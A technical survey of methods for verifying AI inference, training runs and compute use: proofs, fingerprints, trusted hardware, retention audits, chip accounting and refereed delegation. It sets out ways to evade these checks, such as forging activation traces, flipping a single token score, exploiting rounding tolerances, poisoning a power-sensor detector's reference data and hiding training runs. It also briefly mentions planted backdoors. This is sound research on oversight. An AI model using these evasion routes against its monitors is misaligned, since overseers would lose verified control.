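The protocol's security depends on trace separation, the assumption that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the chance of a substituted answer passing is at most the sum of two error rates. If the traces fail to separate in 1% of cases, and the test misses 4% of the traces that do separate, a substituted answer passes at most 5% of the time.

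They tested the assumption on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. One copy had learned to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. The two copies had different activations on 3,522 pictures of dogs that both classified correctly. The researchers found similar differences between versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights.

The team also tried to forge traces. It used gradient descent to search for activations that fit a false answer and tried to work backwards from the answer to the input. In a third attack, it swapped the scores of the most and least likely next tokens and adjusted the earlier activations to match. Across millions of paths, every forgery differed measurably from the genuine trace.

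That result is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the separation value, which compares what the model's weights produce from the false activations with what they produce from the genuine ones. The verifier does not have the genuine activations and can only check whether the claimed values are consistent with each other. In the toy network, the separation value at the output is 2 (15 instead of 13) whichever path the verifier picks, but a verifier who checks the path through *h*1 finds nothing wrong.

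Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that if a provider misstates one activation in a layer of *N*, a single random path finds it with probability 1/*N*. This makes language models easy to cheat with. Llama-2 gives a score to each of 32,000 possible next tokens, and a provider could run the right model, then raise one score so that a different token wins. A random path would start at the altered score only once in 32,000 times. Always starting at the winning token would not solve this, because the provider could lower the true winner's score instead. Checking more paths raises the odds of detection, but even in a layer of 4,096 activations, it takes about 2,800 paths to have a 50% chance of finding a single altered activation. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

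Their guarantee also doesn't cover substitutes that behave almost like the real model, such as a lower-precision copy. Exact recomputation would expose these too, but only if the computation is reproducible bit for bit. Otherwise, the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies, because GPUs round differently from one another even when they run the real model, and a close copy may fit within that tolerance.

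In exchange, the provider's extra work falls from minutes to milliseconds, because it only has to hash the trace and open a few entries. zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one query to Llama-2-7B, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem*. The new proofs are moderately larger than zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and they are not zero-knowledge, so every check reveals some of the weights. This does no harm with an open model, but the owner of a closed one would reveal a little more of its weights with each audit.

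### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a short summary of a model's behaviour that an auditor can compare with a reference. The TOPLOC method records the 128 largest activations of the final layer once every 32 tokens and compresses each record to 258 bytes. To check these records, an auditor needs the weights and a GPU to run the model again. This takes much less computation than generating the answer did, because the auditor already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, put this at about 1% of the original computation. Their system commits to internal values in Merkle trees and has randomly chosen verifiers recompute them, and only one of these verifiers needs to be honest.

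Auditors without the weights can work from the text of the answers alone. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025) asked three open models 20 factual questions, 25 times each. They turned every answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the lists for each model and question. They report that the distance between different models' averages was 32 to 65 times the scatter of one model's answers. These ratios are too high because the paper adds up the distance over all 1,536 numbers but averages the scatter per number. Measured over all 1,536 numbers, the scatter is about 39 times larger (the square root of 1,536), or roughly as large as the distances. Auditors can still tell these models apart by averaging many answers, but often not from a single answer.

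Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, give the customer a fingerprint to check within each request. They start from a method that hides the prompt from the provider. Two servers each receive a random-looking share of the prompt, compute on the shares together and return results that only the customer can combine. The customer inserts three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt and blocks any influence between them and the real text. The customer then checks the sentinels' logits (the scores for every possible next token) against a public table of those the genuine model gives for many such three-token sequences. Since the servers can't tell which tokens are sentinels, they can't use the right model only for the sentinels.

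The fingerprints are very sensitive. The table below shows the difference between two fingerprints, summed over all their logits. For honest reruns it lists the largest difference found, and for everything else it lists the smallest.

| Compared with the genuine model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, with different rounding on the GPU | 4 | 11 |
| After a single step of further training | 471 | 1,090 |
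| Slightly compressed weight matrices | 833 | 7,223 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model of the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which separates honest from dishonest behaviour in all these tests. The tests included lower-precision copies, which Cai and colleagues' text classifiers could not detect.

But a provider could run the right model and leave out part of the prompt. With 128 real tokens and three sentinels, skipping one token at random avoids all the sentinels 98% of the time. In an improved version, "logit fingerprinting with noise", the customer also mixes one of 100 noise patterns into the real tokens, and a small trained program reads the pattern back from the model's output at each position. The provider doesn't know which pattern was used, so if it skips a token, it has at most a 1% chance of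 passing.

The program identifies the pattern correctly about 99% of the time. If that rate applies to each token and the errors are independent, all 128 tokens pass in only 28% of honest runs. Accepting a few mismatches would let more honest runs pass, but it would also let a provider skip a few tokens. The protocol also fails if the two servers collude, since together they can read the prompt and find the sentinels. The customer also has to trust whoever computed the public table and trained the noise programs.

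On Llama-2-7B, the protocol took 22.1 seconds to produce one token, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. A 100-token reply took 38 minutes, compared with 10 hours, so the protocol was about 15 times faster in both cases. FlashProve is now faster for longer texts, though it was tested on a newer GPU. The protocol still has the advantage of privacy, because a provider that uses FlashProve can read the prompt. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a faster way to get both privacy and verification. Its protocol also uses two servers that must not collude, and it runs 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, the system Pal and colleagues used to run their protocol.

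### What trusted hardware attests

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor or a whole protected machine. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory so that the computer's owner cannot see what happens inside. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the code it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. The customer compares the hash with that of published source code and encrypts the prompt so that only the attested machine can read it.

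Running a model on trusted hardware takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, because the model runs almost as usual. Yuan and colleagues cite up to a twofold slowdown for ordinary processors. An attestation can also cover more than the model, since it identifies the program that handles the prompt. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing this kind of inference.

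The attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is safe. NEAR AI, which sells confidential inference, ran its models with the open-source program SGLang. In November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to break into one of the company's servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. SGLang ran inside the protected environment, so the encryption gave no protection against an attack through it.

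Miller explains that the attack used a control route in SGLang for updating a model's weights, where data sent to the route can run as code. NEAR AI had not set the password that protects such routes, and a second bug, in the company's own proxy, let an outside request reach one of them. All of this was in public code, but publishing code for inspection helps only if someone finds the flaw before an attacker does. Volunteer reviewers at the app company teemoon had noted the missing password in August but overlooked both steps the attacker used.

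Other weak points lie outside the protected machine. Venice, a reseller, offers encrypted access to models on such machines, but the key for encrypting the answer travels in a plain header that Venice's own server rewrites on every request. An insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's, had missed this. Yuan and colleagues point out that a provider can also show a genuine attestation for one machine and answer requests from a different one. To rule this out, the customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the attested machine.

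### Attacks by the owner of the machine

Trusted hardware also has to withstand its owner, because a provider suspected of cheating can open the server and attach equipment. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop, an attack that combines control of the server with an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and its DDR5 memory. The attacker records encrypted data and later feeds the old version back to the processor. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because outdated data still decrypt correctly. The attack works against protection technologies from both Intel and AMD.

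TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used a similar device to recover keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid-looking attestation for an unprotected machine. Physical attacks take skill and access to the server, so they matter less to a customer who fears outside hackers than to one who distrusts the provider. Guards and cameras in the data centre can make these attacks harder, but then the customer has to trust whoever runs the data centre.

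### A promise to keep no data

Many providers promise zero data retention, meaning that they don't routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. A proof of inference cannot show that a provider keeps this promise, because a provider that also copies the prompt to disk can give the same answer with an equally valid proof. Sampled openings and fingerprints cannot show it either, for the same reason.

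To test such promises, Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, so any use of a key showed which prompt someone had read. At least three providers leaked customers' data, and none knew until Dragos told them. At one, intruders took every request the team sent during a few short periods and began trying some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention.

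OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers, acted on these findings. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that OpenRouter had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. Some endpoints lost that status only as a precaution, so 125 is not the number found to have broken a zero-retention promise.

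A login attempt with a planted key is strong evidence that someone copied the prompt. A visit to a planted address is weaker evidence, because an automatic scanner might open links while a request is being processed. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, explained such visits by saying that its security system had extracted addresses from some requests, including zero-retention ones, and visited some of them. But the system had also stored the addresses in logs, so part of those prompts did remain on record. If nobody uses the planted keys or addresses, that shows very little, because a provider could store every prompt for years without using them.

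Trusted hardware could in principle prevent a provider from keeping prompts, if the attested code has no way to save them and the owner cannot read the memory. Phala, which runs models only on such hardware, sells its service partly on this basis. Miller reports that Phala was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped. The breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the hardware's protection, and the attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside that protection. Miller argues that the hardware would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

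### How repeated checks add up

A check that often misses can still expose a provider that cheats all the time. If it catches a substituted answer with probability *d*, and the verifier independently audits *n* substituted answers, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

With *d* = 5%, 20 audits catch the provider 64% of the time and 100 audits catch it 99.4% of the time. A single substituted answer still goes undetected 95% of the time.

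Detection is less likely if the provider cheats only occasionally. If it substitutes one answer in ten and the verifier picks answers at random, each audit has a 0.5% chance of catching it. A hundred audits then catch it only 39% of the time, and getting back to 99.4% takes about 1,020. The audits also have to look like ordinary requests, or the provider can be honest only when audited. Repetition does not help with cheating that the check cannot detect, because if *d* is zero, the chance of detection stays zero for any number of audits.

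False alarms add up in the same way. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of honest answers, 100 audits will produce at least one false alarm for 63% of honest providers. An auditor using such a check has to count failures and compare them with the number expected from an honest provider. Path openings avoid this problem when the arithmetic is exact, because an honest trace always passes and a single failure is enough to show that a trace is not honest.

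Probabilistic checks therefore suit claims about a provider's regular practice, such as serving the advertised model at full precision. Substituting a cheaper model saves money only if the provider does so often, which gives auditors many chances to notice. A customer also loses little from any one worse answer. Anchuri and colleagues add that a heavy penalty can deter a provider even when the chance of detection per answer is low.

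They are a poor fit for claims about a single important answer. Someone who alters one payment instruction needs to succeed only once, and can choose the change that is hardest to detect. For the altered token score with odds of 1 in 32,000, even 100 independent checks would find it only 0.3% of the time. A customer relying on such an answer needs a full proof before acting. They are also unsuitable for promises that something never happens, such as zero retention, because one leak breaks the promise and no later audit can undo it. A customer with secrets is better protected by a system that prevents copying, or by leaving the secrets out of the prompt.

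## Claims about training runs, test scores and the use of chips

A developer can prove a model's test score by proving each of the model's answers and then the arithmetic that turns them into a percentage. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this for many types of model, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer publishes a hash of the private weights and, for every input in a public test, a proof that weights with this hash produce the stated output. Anyone can then work out the score. A competitor could train a copy of the model on the published outputs, so the developer may prefer to keep them private. In that case the developer adds one more proof, which shows that all the others are valid and reveals only the score. But then outsiders can't check, for example, whether a face-recognition model with high overall accuracy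 does much worse on some groups of people.

The hash also lets customers check that the product uses the model that was tested. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produced it. The provider can answer immediately and generate proofs only when challenged, which saves computation. Each proof covers a single answer, so customers have to challenge answers at random to learn about the provider's regular practice.

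In 2024, proving test scores worked only for small models, such as handwritten-digit classifiers and a small imitation of GPT-2. At FlashProve's speed, proving Llama 4 Maverick's score on a 1,000-question test would take about 2.6 hours on one H100, provided that each question and its answer fit into 1,024 tokens, which excludes tests that need long reasoning.

### What a proven score leaves open

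A proven test score shows that the developer has a model that reaches that score, but not how the developer got the model or why it chose that test.

The simplest way to get a misleading score is to train on the test. A model that has memorised the answers scores 100%, and the proof of its score is valid because the model did give those answers. The developer can rule this out by committing to the weights before an independent tester writes the questions. Alternatively, the tester can write the questions earlier and publish a commitment to them. This shows that nobody changed the questions after seeing the model, but everyone has to trust the tester to keep them secret. In both cases the questions can be used only once, because the developer sees them when it runs the model and could train its next model on them.

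A developer can also test many models and publish only the best result. Suppose twenty versions of a model would each get 70% of such questions right in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, luck typically shifts a score by four or five percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the twenty will score about 79% on average. With 1,000 questions, it will score about 73%. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so the real gain is usually smaller. Committing to a model before seeing the questions prevents this only if the developer commits to a single one. A developer that commits to twenty can open the commitment to the best and leave the rest sealed. Outsiders therefore need a public record of how many models the developer entered, and a rule requiring it to report every score.

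The developer may also choose the test, the instructions, the number of attempts per question or the grading method after seeing the results. A test plan published in advance commits the developer to all of these and to a date for the results, so that people notice if the results never appear. If another AI model grades the answers, the plan has to name that model, and the developer has to prove the grader's runs as well. Publishing only a hash of the plan is not enough, since a developer could hash several plans and later reveal the most convenient one. Even a public plan doesn't stop a developer from rehearsing on a public test and writing the plan once it knows the outcome, so commitments help most when the questions are new and someone other than the developer controls them.

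Governments may want to test each other's models as well. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using trusted hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. The hardware could also hide the test questions from the developer, so that the tester could reuse them. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and that the science of testing is too young to measure many important properties of AI systems.

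### Re-running parts of a training run

A test score shows little about how a developer trained the model, which matters if a rule limits the computing power or data used in training. Training changes the model's weights over many steps. In each step, the developer runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. The developer then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

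In proof-of-learning, a scheme by Jia and colleagues, the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and records which examples it used between saves. A verifier loads one of these checkpoints, repeats the training steps up to the next checkpoint and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats only some intervals.

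GPUs round differently, so a verifier who re-runs training must accept small differences in the resulting weights. A dishonest developer can exploit this tolerance. Suppose honest training would take a weight from 1.00 to 0.90 in one interval, and the verifier accepts anything within 0.01 of that result. The developer can claim 0.91. The next re-run starts from the claimed value, so the developer can add another 0.01 in that interval. Over 100 intervals, the deviations can total 1.00 even though every check passes.

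Jia and colleagues had the verifier re-run the intervals in which the weights changed most, because they expected forgeries to contain large jumps. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers got around this rule and exploited the tolerance. Other researchers then argued that a provably secure version would first require solving hard open problems in learning theory.

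Zhao and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker goal, incentive security, where cheating may sometimes succeed but is unprofitable. They designed their scheme for a blockchain on which people earn rewards by training models instead of solving useless puzzles. The system assigns the random seeds that determine details such as the order of the training examples, so the verifier can re-run a few randomly chosen stages and demand an almost exact match. Someone who skips a tenth of the stages saves a tenth of the computing cost, but with three random checks they lose the reward 27% of the time. If the reward at least covers the cost of honest training, skipping stages loses more on average than it saves. The assigned seeds also stop people from handing in a model they trained earlier.

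As training gets longer, the verifier's computation shrinks as a share of the computation used for training. For *E* passes through the data, this share falls in proportion to (log *E*)/*E*, or to 1/*E* if the trainer puts up a stake about as large as the reward.

The scheme assumes that people cheat only to save on computing costs. A company that plants a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) may gain far more than it could lose.

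### A design for the largest training runs

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations of training to identify models that may pose systemic risk, and regulators rely on developers to report the number. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to check such reports without revealing the model:

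1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. The procedure includes the model's architecture, which stays secret.
2. At every training step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in each layer. The developer adds these roots to a public chain of hashes.
3. Devices on the cables between servers hash the messages that the servers exchange.
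4. An auditor picks random parts of the run. The developer re-runs them from saved weights and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the procedure, the published roots and the hashes of the network traffic.

The network devices are necessary because a developer could otherwise publish a consistent set of hashes for computations that never took place.

The proof here has to cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, whereas FlashProve converts the model to whole numbers. The design splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and describes every multiplication and rounding with equations between whole numbers. This takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and the addition that follows it. Sumcheck doesn't work here because it needs sums that come out the same in any order, and floating-point sums may not. The auditor instead checks a random sample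 of the entries in each matrix product. With 4,605 entries, the chance of missing errors in 1% of the matrix is about 1 in 10^20. But a typical matrix in such a model has over 33 million entries, and the check would miss a change to just one of them more than 99.9% of the time.

The design includes three types of proof:

- **Genesis proof.** This covers one complete training step at the start, on examples that the auditor picks at random from the committed dataset. It shows that the committed procedure matches what the GPUs actually do.
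- **Step proofs.** These cover the parts of later steps that the auditor selects.
- **Ex-ante attestations.** These enforce limits that the developer has accepted in advance. For a limit on computing, each step proof updates a running total of operations, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof if the total is above the limit.

Large violations of a computing limit would be fairly easy to catch. If a developer secretly trained on twice as much data as it had committed to, half the batches would come from outside the committed dataset. Checking seven batches at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of the outside batches.

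Most of the system has not been built. The re-runs require training to be exactly repeatable, and the researchers measured a resulting slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, an open Meta model with 405 billion weights, they estimate that the developer's costs would rise by about 2% to 10% and that proving a single full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. Their sample budget covers full proofs of only 10 steps out of 100,000, plus thousands of smaller checks.

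Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of the gradient, in native floating-point arithmetic for a language model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, training spread over several data centres, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, but this depends on progress with thirteen open problems.

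### Auditing outsourced training

Verification is easier when a customer hires a provider to train an open model further on the customer's own data. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) built and tested an "optimistic" system for this, which accepts the provider's work unless a random audit finds a problem.

The customer publishes the initial model, the data and the complete training procedure. The provider saves checkpoints at regular intervals and, after training, posts a Merkle root of them all. Public randomness determines which intervals a committee will re-run, but only after the root is posted. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of at every step cuts storage almost 2,000-fold.

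The committee compares gradients instead of weights. It computes the gradient at the endpoint of its own re-run and at the provider's endpoint, using the same examples. It then looks at how the differences are distributed, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to only a few weights. To measure how much honest runs differ, Su and colleagues repeated training on ten types of GPU. In their tests of attacks, they allowed differences three times as large.

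OVIG detected every instance of skipped data, outdated gradients, reduced precision and tampered data in these tests, which covered language models, an image classifier and an image generator. An attacker who knew OVIG's limits and stayed within them failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. The audits increased computation by 14.3%. OVIG rejected at most 1.1% of intervals of honest work, and this highest rate occurred when the researchers reused limits calibrated on a different dataset. At that rate, an audit of ten intervals would fail an honest provider about one time in ten.

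OVIG's guarantee holds only if most committee members are honest, someone has calibrated the limits honestly, and the provider keeps its evidence available and cannot predict the audit. The guarantee covers only deviations that show up in the gradients. The committee also needs the model and the data, so OVIG is unsuitable for a developer that wants to keep them secret.

OVIG also assumes that the provider wants to maximise its profit. A provider that fails an audit loses its reward and pays a penalty from its deposit. For honesty to pay, the penalty *L* must satisfy

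*L* > (*S* + (1 − *p*) × *V*) / (*p* − *e*) − *R*

where *S* is the cost that cheating saves, *V* is any other benefit from undetected cheating, *p* is the chance of detection, *e* is the chance that an honest provider fails and *R* is the reward. Suppose the reward is $100,000, cheating saves $40,000, and audits catch 30% of cheats and wrongly fail 0.5% of honest providers. A penalty of $36,000 is then enough. If someone offers the provider $1 million to plant a backdoor, the penalty has to be over $2.4 million.

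### Undeclared training runs

All these methods check only training runs that somebody has declared. A proof about one computation doesn't show that there were no others, so a developer could prove that one run stayed below a legal limit and secretly conduct a larger one on other chips. This completeness problem is especially serious for agreements between states, which have the resources to hide a violation and may refuse to limit themselves if they can't tell whether their rivals comply.

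*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers have to check that the declared uses of AI chips are reported accurately and follow the rules. They also have to establish that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres.

In known data centres, verifiers can use compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator declares work that took 6.9 million, and the verifier confirms this by re-running samples, 300,000 remain unexplained. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 10 million chip-hours, so a 300,000 chip-hour gap is a concern only if it persists or if many sites have one. But a gap that is safe today may be too large in a few years, because developers keep finding ways to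 train capable models with less computing. An agreement also has to specify which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could be used to break the rules.

### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
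|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips, after more research |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total chip use, while trusted chips re-run samples | Could fit existing chips, after more research |
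| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to implement |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Fairly simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence with their usual methods | Already in use for other purposes |

They expect that states could get around the first three until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The other three are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme, for instance, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

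Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras, while most other methods need years of research. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make AI chips and developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many small sites. However, counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools.

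One of Scher and Thiergart's more practical ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's input and output text, but not the much larger gradients that chips exchange during training. This would require only small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access.

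Researchers have since tested analogue sensors against an operator who tries to hide training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded the current while the GPU was idle or running a language model. A program learned these patterns and raised an alarm when the current departed from them. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

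An operator could sabotage the program by secretly training during the reference recordings. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the program miss training that ran alongside ordinary use. It also raised no false alarms, so the verifier would have no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment used a small model on a single GPU, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detection program.

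Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor can later pick some of the hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computations. If the operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing this. The device also changes the timing of messages and rewrites parts of their headers so the operator cannot hide information there. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because the operator can read the outgoing hashes through an optical splitter and check that nothing else is sent with them.

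Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not yet built it. It would make it hard to send the results of secret training out of the data centre over the network, but it would not prevent the training itself. Guards or cameras would still have to make sure that nobody carries the results out on a disk.

Neither method can find a hidden data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a violator could develop a banned training method in a small secret data centre and then use it in a large, monitored one. Inspectors could catch this only if they also reviewed the code of declared training runs. Export checks could make a hidden data centre harder to assemble. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could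 introduce these checks in about a year.

### Allowing only approved models

An agreement might allow certain data centres to run existing AI models but not to train or deploy new ones. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements" (rules that slow down AI development). *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also lists a requirement to deploy only approved models among the rules its proposed system could check.

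To enforce such a rule, an authority could publish a list of commitments to approved models. A device at the edge of the data centre would hash every outgoing answer, and the operator would have to prove that randomly chosen answers came from a model on the list. Even if proving an answer takes 70 times the GPU time of generating it, as with FlashProve, proving one answer in a thousand would add only about 7% to the total GPU time. The institute still tentatively prefers to examine samples in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they mature.

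The proofs would cover only the answers that leave the data centre. If the centre's chips trained a banned model overnight, the training would produce no answers to check. The authority would also need compute accounting or sensors to detect the missing chip-hours, and controls on outgoing data to keep the new model's weights from leaving.

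## Settling a disagreement between two computers with a weak referee

A customer can also check a computation by giving the same job to two or more parties and comparing their results. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, and a referee with little computing power can find out which without repeating the whole job. This is called refereed delegation, and the customer can be the referee. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed how to do this for any program a computer can run efficiently. Their method needs only one honest party, whereas a majority vote needs most of the parties to be honest. They built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on cloud servers. One of the protocols in the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), is now in commercial use.

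### Finding the step where two computations part

A running program passes through a series of states, each consisting of everything in the computer's memory at that moment. A fixed rule turns each state into the next. If two parties start from the same state and end in different ones, their states must first differ after some step. Both had the same state before that step, and the rule allows only one result, so at least one of them got the step wrong. A referee can find out who made the mistake by running only that step.

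The referee can use repeated halving to find a step where the two computers agree on the state before it but disagree on the state after it. Suppose A and B run a program of 1,024 steps, and B makes an error in step 700. They agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The referee asks both for a hash of the state after step 512. If the hashes match, the referee searches the second half of the program. Otherwise, it searches the first half.

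| Round | State compared | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | match | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | differ | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | match | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | differ | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | match | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | match | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | match | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | differ | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | match | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | match | 700 |

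Doubling the length of the program adds only one round, so a billion steps take 30.

B gains nothing by lying about the states in between. Whatever B answers, the two parties agree on the state before the remaining steps and disagree on the state after them. When one step is left, its starting state is correct because A computed it honestly and B agreed. The referee runs that step and gets A's result.

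The referee doesn't need the whole state to check a single step, because a processor step reads and changes only a few places in memory. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), each party sends a log of what the step read and wrote, and the referee computes the next hash from it. With more than two parties, the referee repeats the search among those that remain. Each search eliminates at least one party, so *p* parties need at most *p* searches. An honest party may have to take part in all of them, which gives an attacker a reason to flood the referee with false claims. *Dave* (2024), a design for disputes on blockchains, limits this work by sorting the claims into small groups and running the matches in each group at the same time.

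A party that stops answering has to lose, or it could block the verdict forever. *Dave* therefore ends a match either by checking one step or by a timeout, so an honest party can lose by going offline.

*Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gives a protocol that settles a disagreement in a single round of questions, without assumptions about hash functions, but only for a restricted class of computations.

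### Verde

A processor's steps are the wrong unit for settling disputes about machine learning, because the state of a training run can fill many gigabytes and GPUs carry out thousands of operations at once. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted refereed delegation to this setting. Most of them work at Gensyn, which develops blockchain-based infrastructure for machine learning. The customer specifies the model, its initial weights, the training data and the training procedure, and two trainers each carry out the run. The referee knows the specification but could not train the model itself.

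Phase one finds the first training step at which the trainers diverge. The state consists of the weights and the optimizer state, which is data that the training method keeps from step to step. Hashing both after every step would be slow, because hashing them once takes about 15 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on an ordinary processor. The trainers therefore save only a limited number of checkpoints and add more closely spaced ones later if there is a dispute.

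For example, a run of 8,000 steps might have a checkpoint every 400 steps, or 20 in total. The trainers send the referee all 20 hashes, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. Both trainers then re-run the 400 steps before that checkpoint and save a new one every 20 steps. After another comparison, they re-run 20 steps and save every one. Three comparisons are enough to find the step, while halving would take 13. With *N* checkpoints at each level, each trainer has to repeat this share of the run:

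1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + …

For *N* = 20 this is under 6%. With 100 checkpoints it falls to about 1%, but the 8-billion-weight model's checkpoints then take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

Phase two searches within the disputed step. A training step is a graph of operators, such as matrix products and softmax functions, in a fixed order. For each operator, the trainers record its type, its connections to other operators, and hashes of the numbers that go in and come out. They hash each record and send the referee the list of hashes. The checkpoint hash from phase one is the Merkle root of this same list, so a trainer cannot change its story between the phases. The referee finds the first record on which the trainers disagree and asks both to open it. What happens next depends on where the records differ:

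- **The operator or its connections.** The referee compares both records with the customer's specification.
- **The numbers going in.** If they come from the previous checkpoint or the training data, only the honest trainer can produce a Merkle proof for them. If they come from an earlier operator, the trainers have already agreed on that operator's output, and the referee looks it up.
- **The numbers coming out.** The referee runs this one operator on the agreed inputs.

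The referee thus needs to compute only hashes to catch a trainer that secretly swaps in other training data. When the referee has to run an operator, doing so takes about a hundredth of the resources that the whole model needs. The referee can also split a large matrix product into smaller ones that each need only a few dozen megabytes of memory.

### Why honest machines disagree

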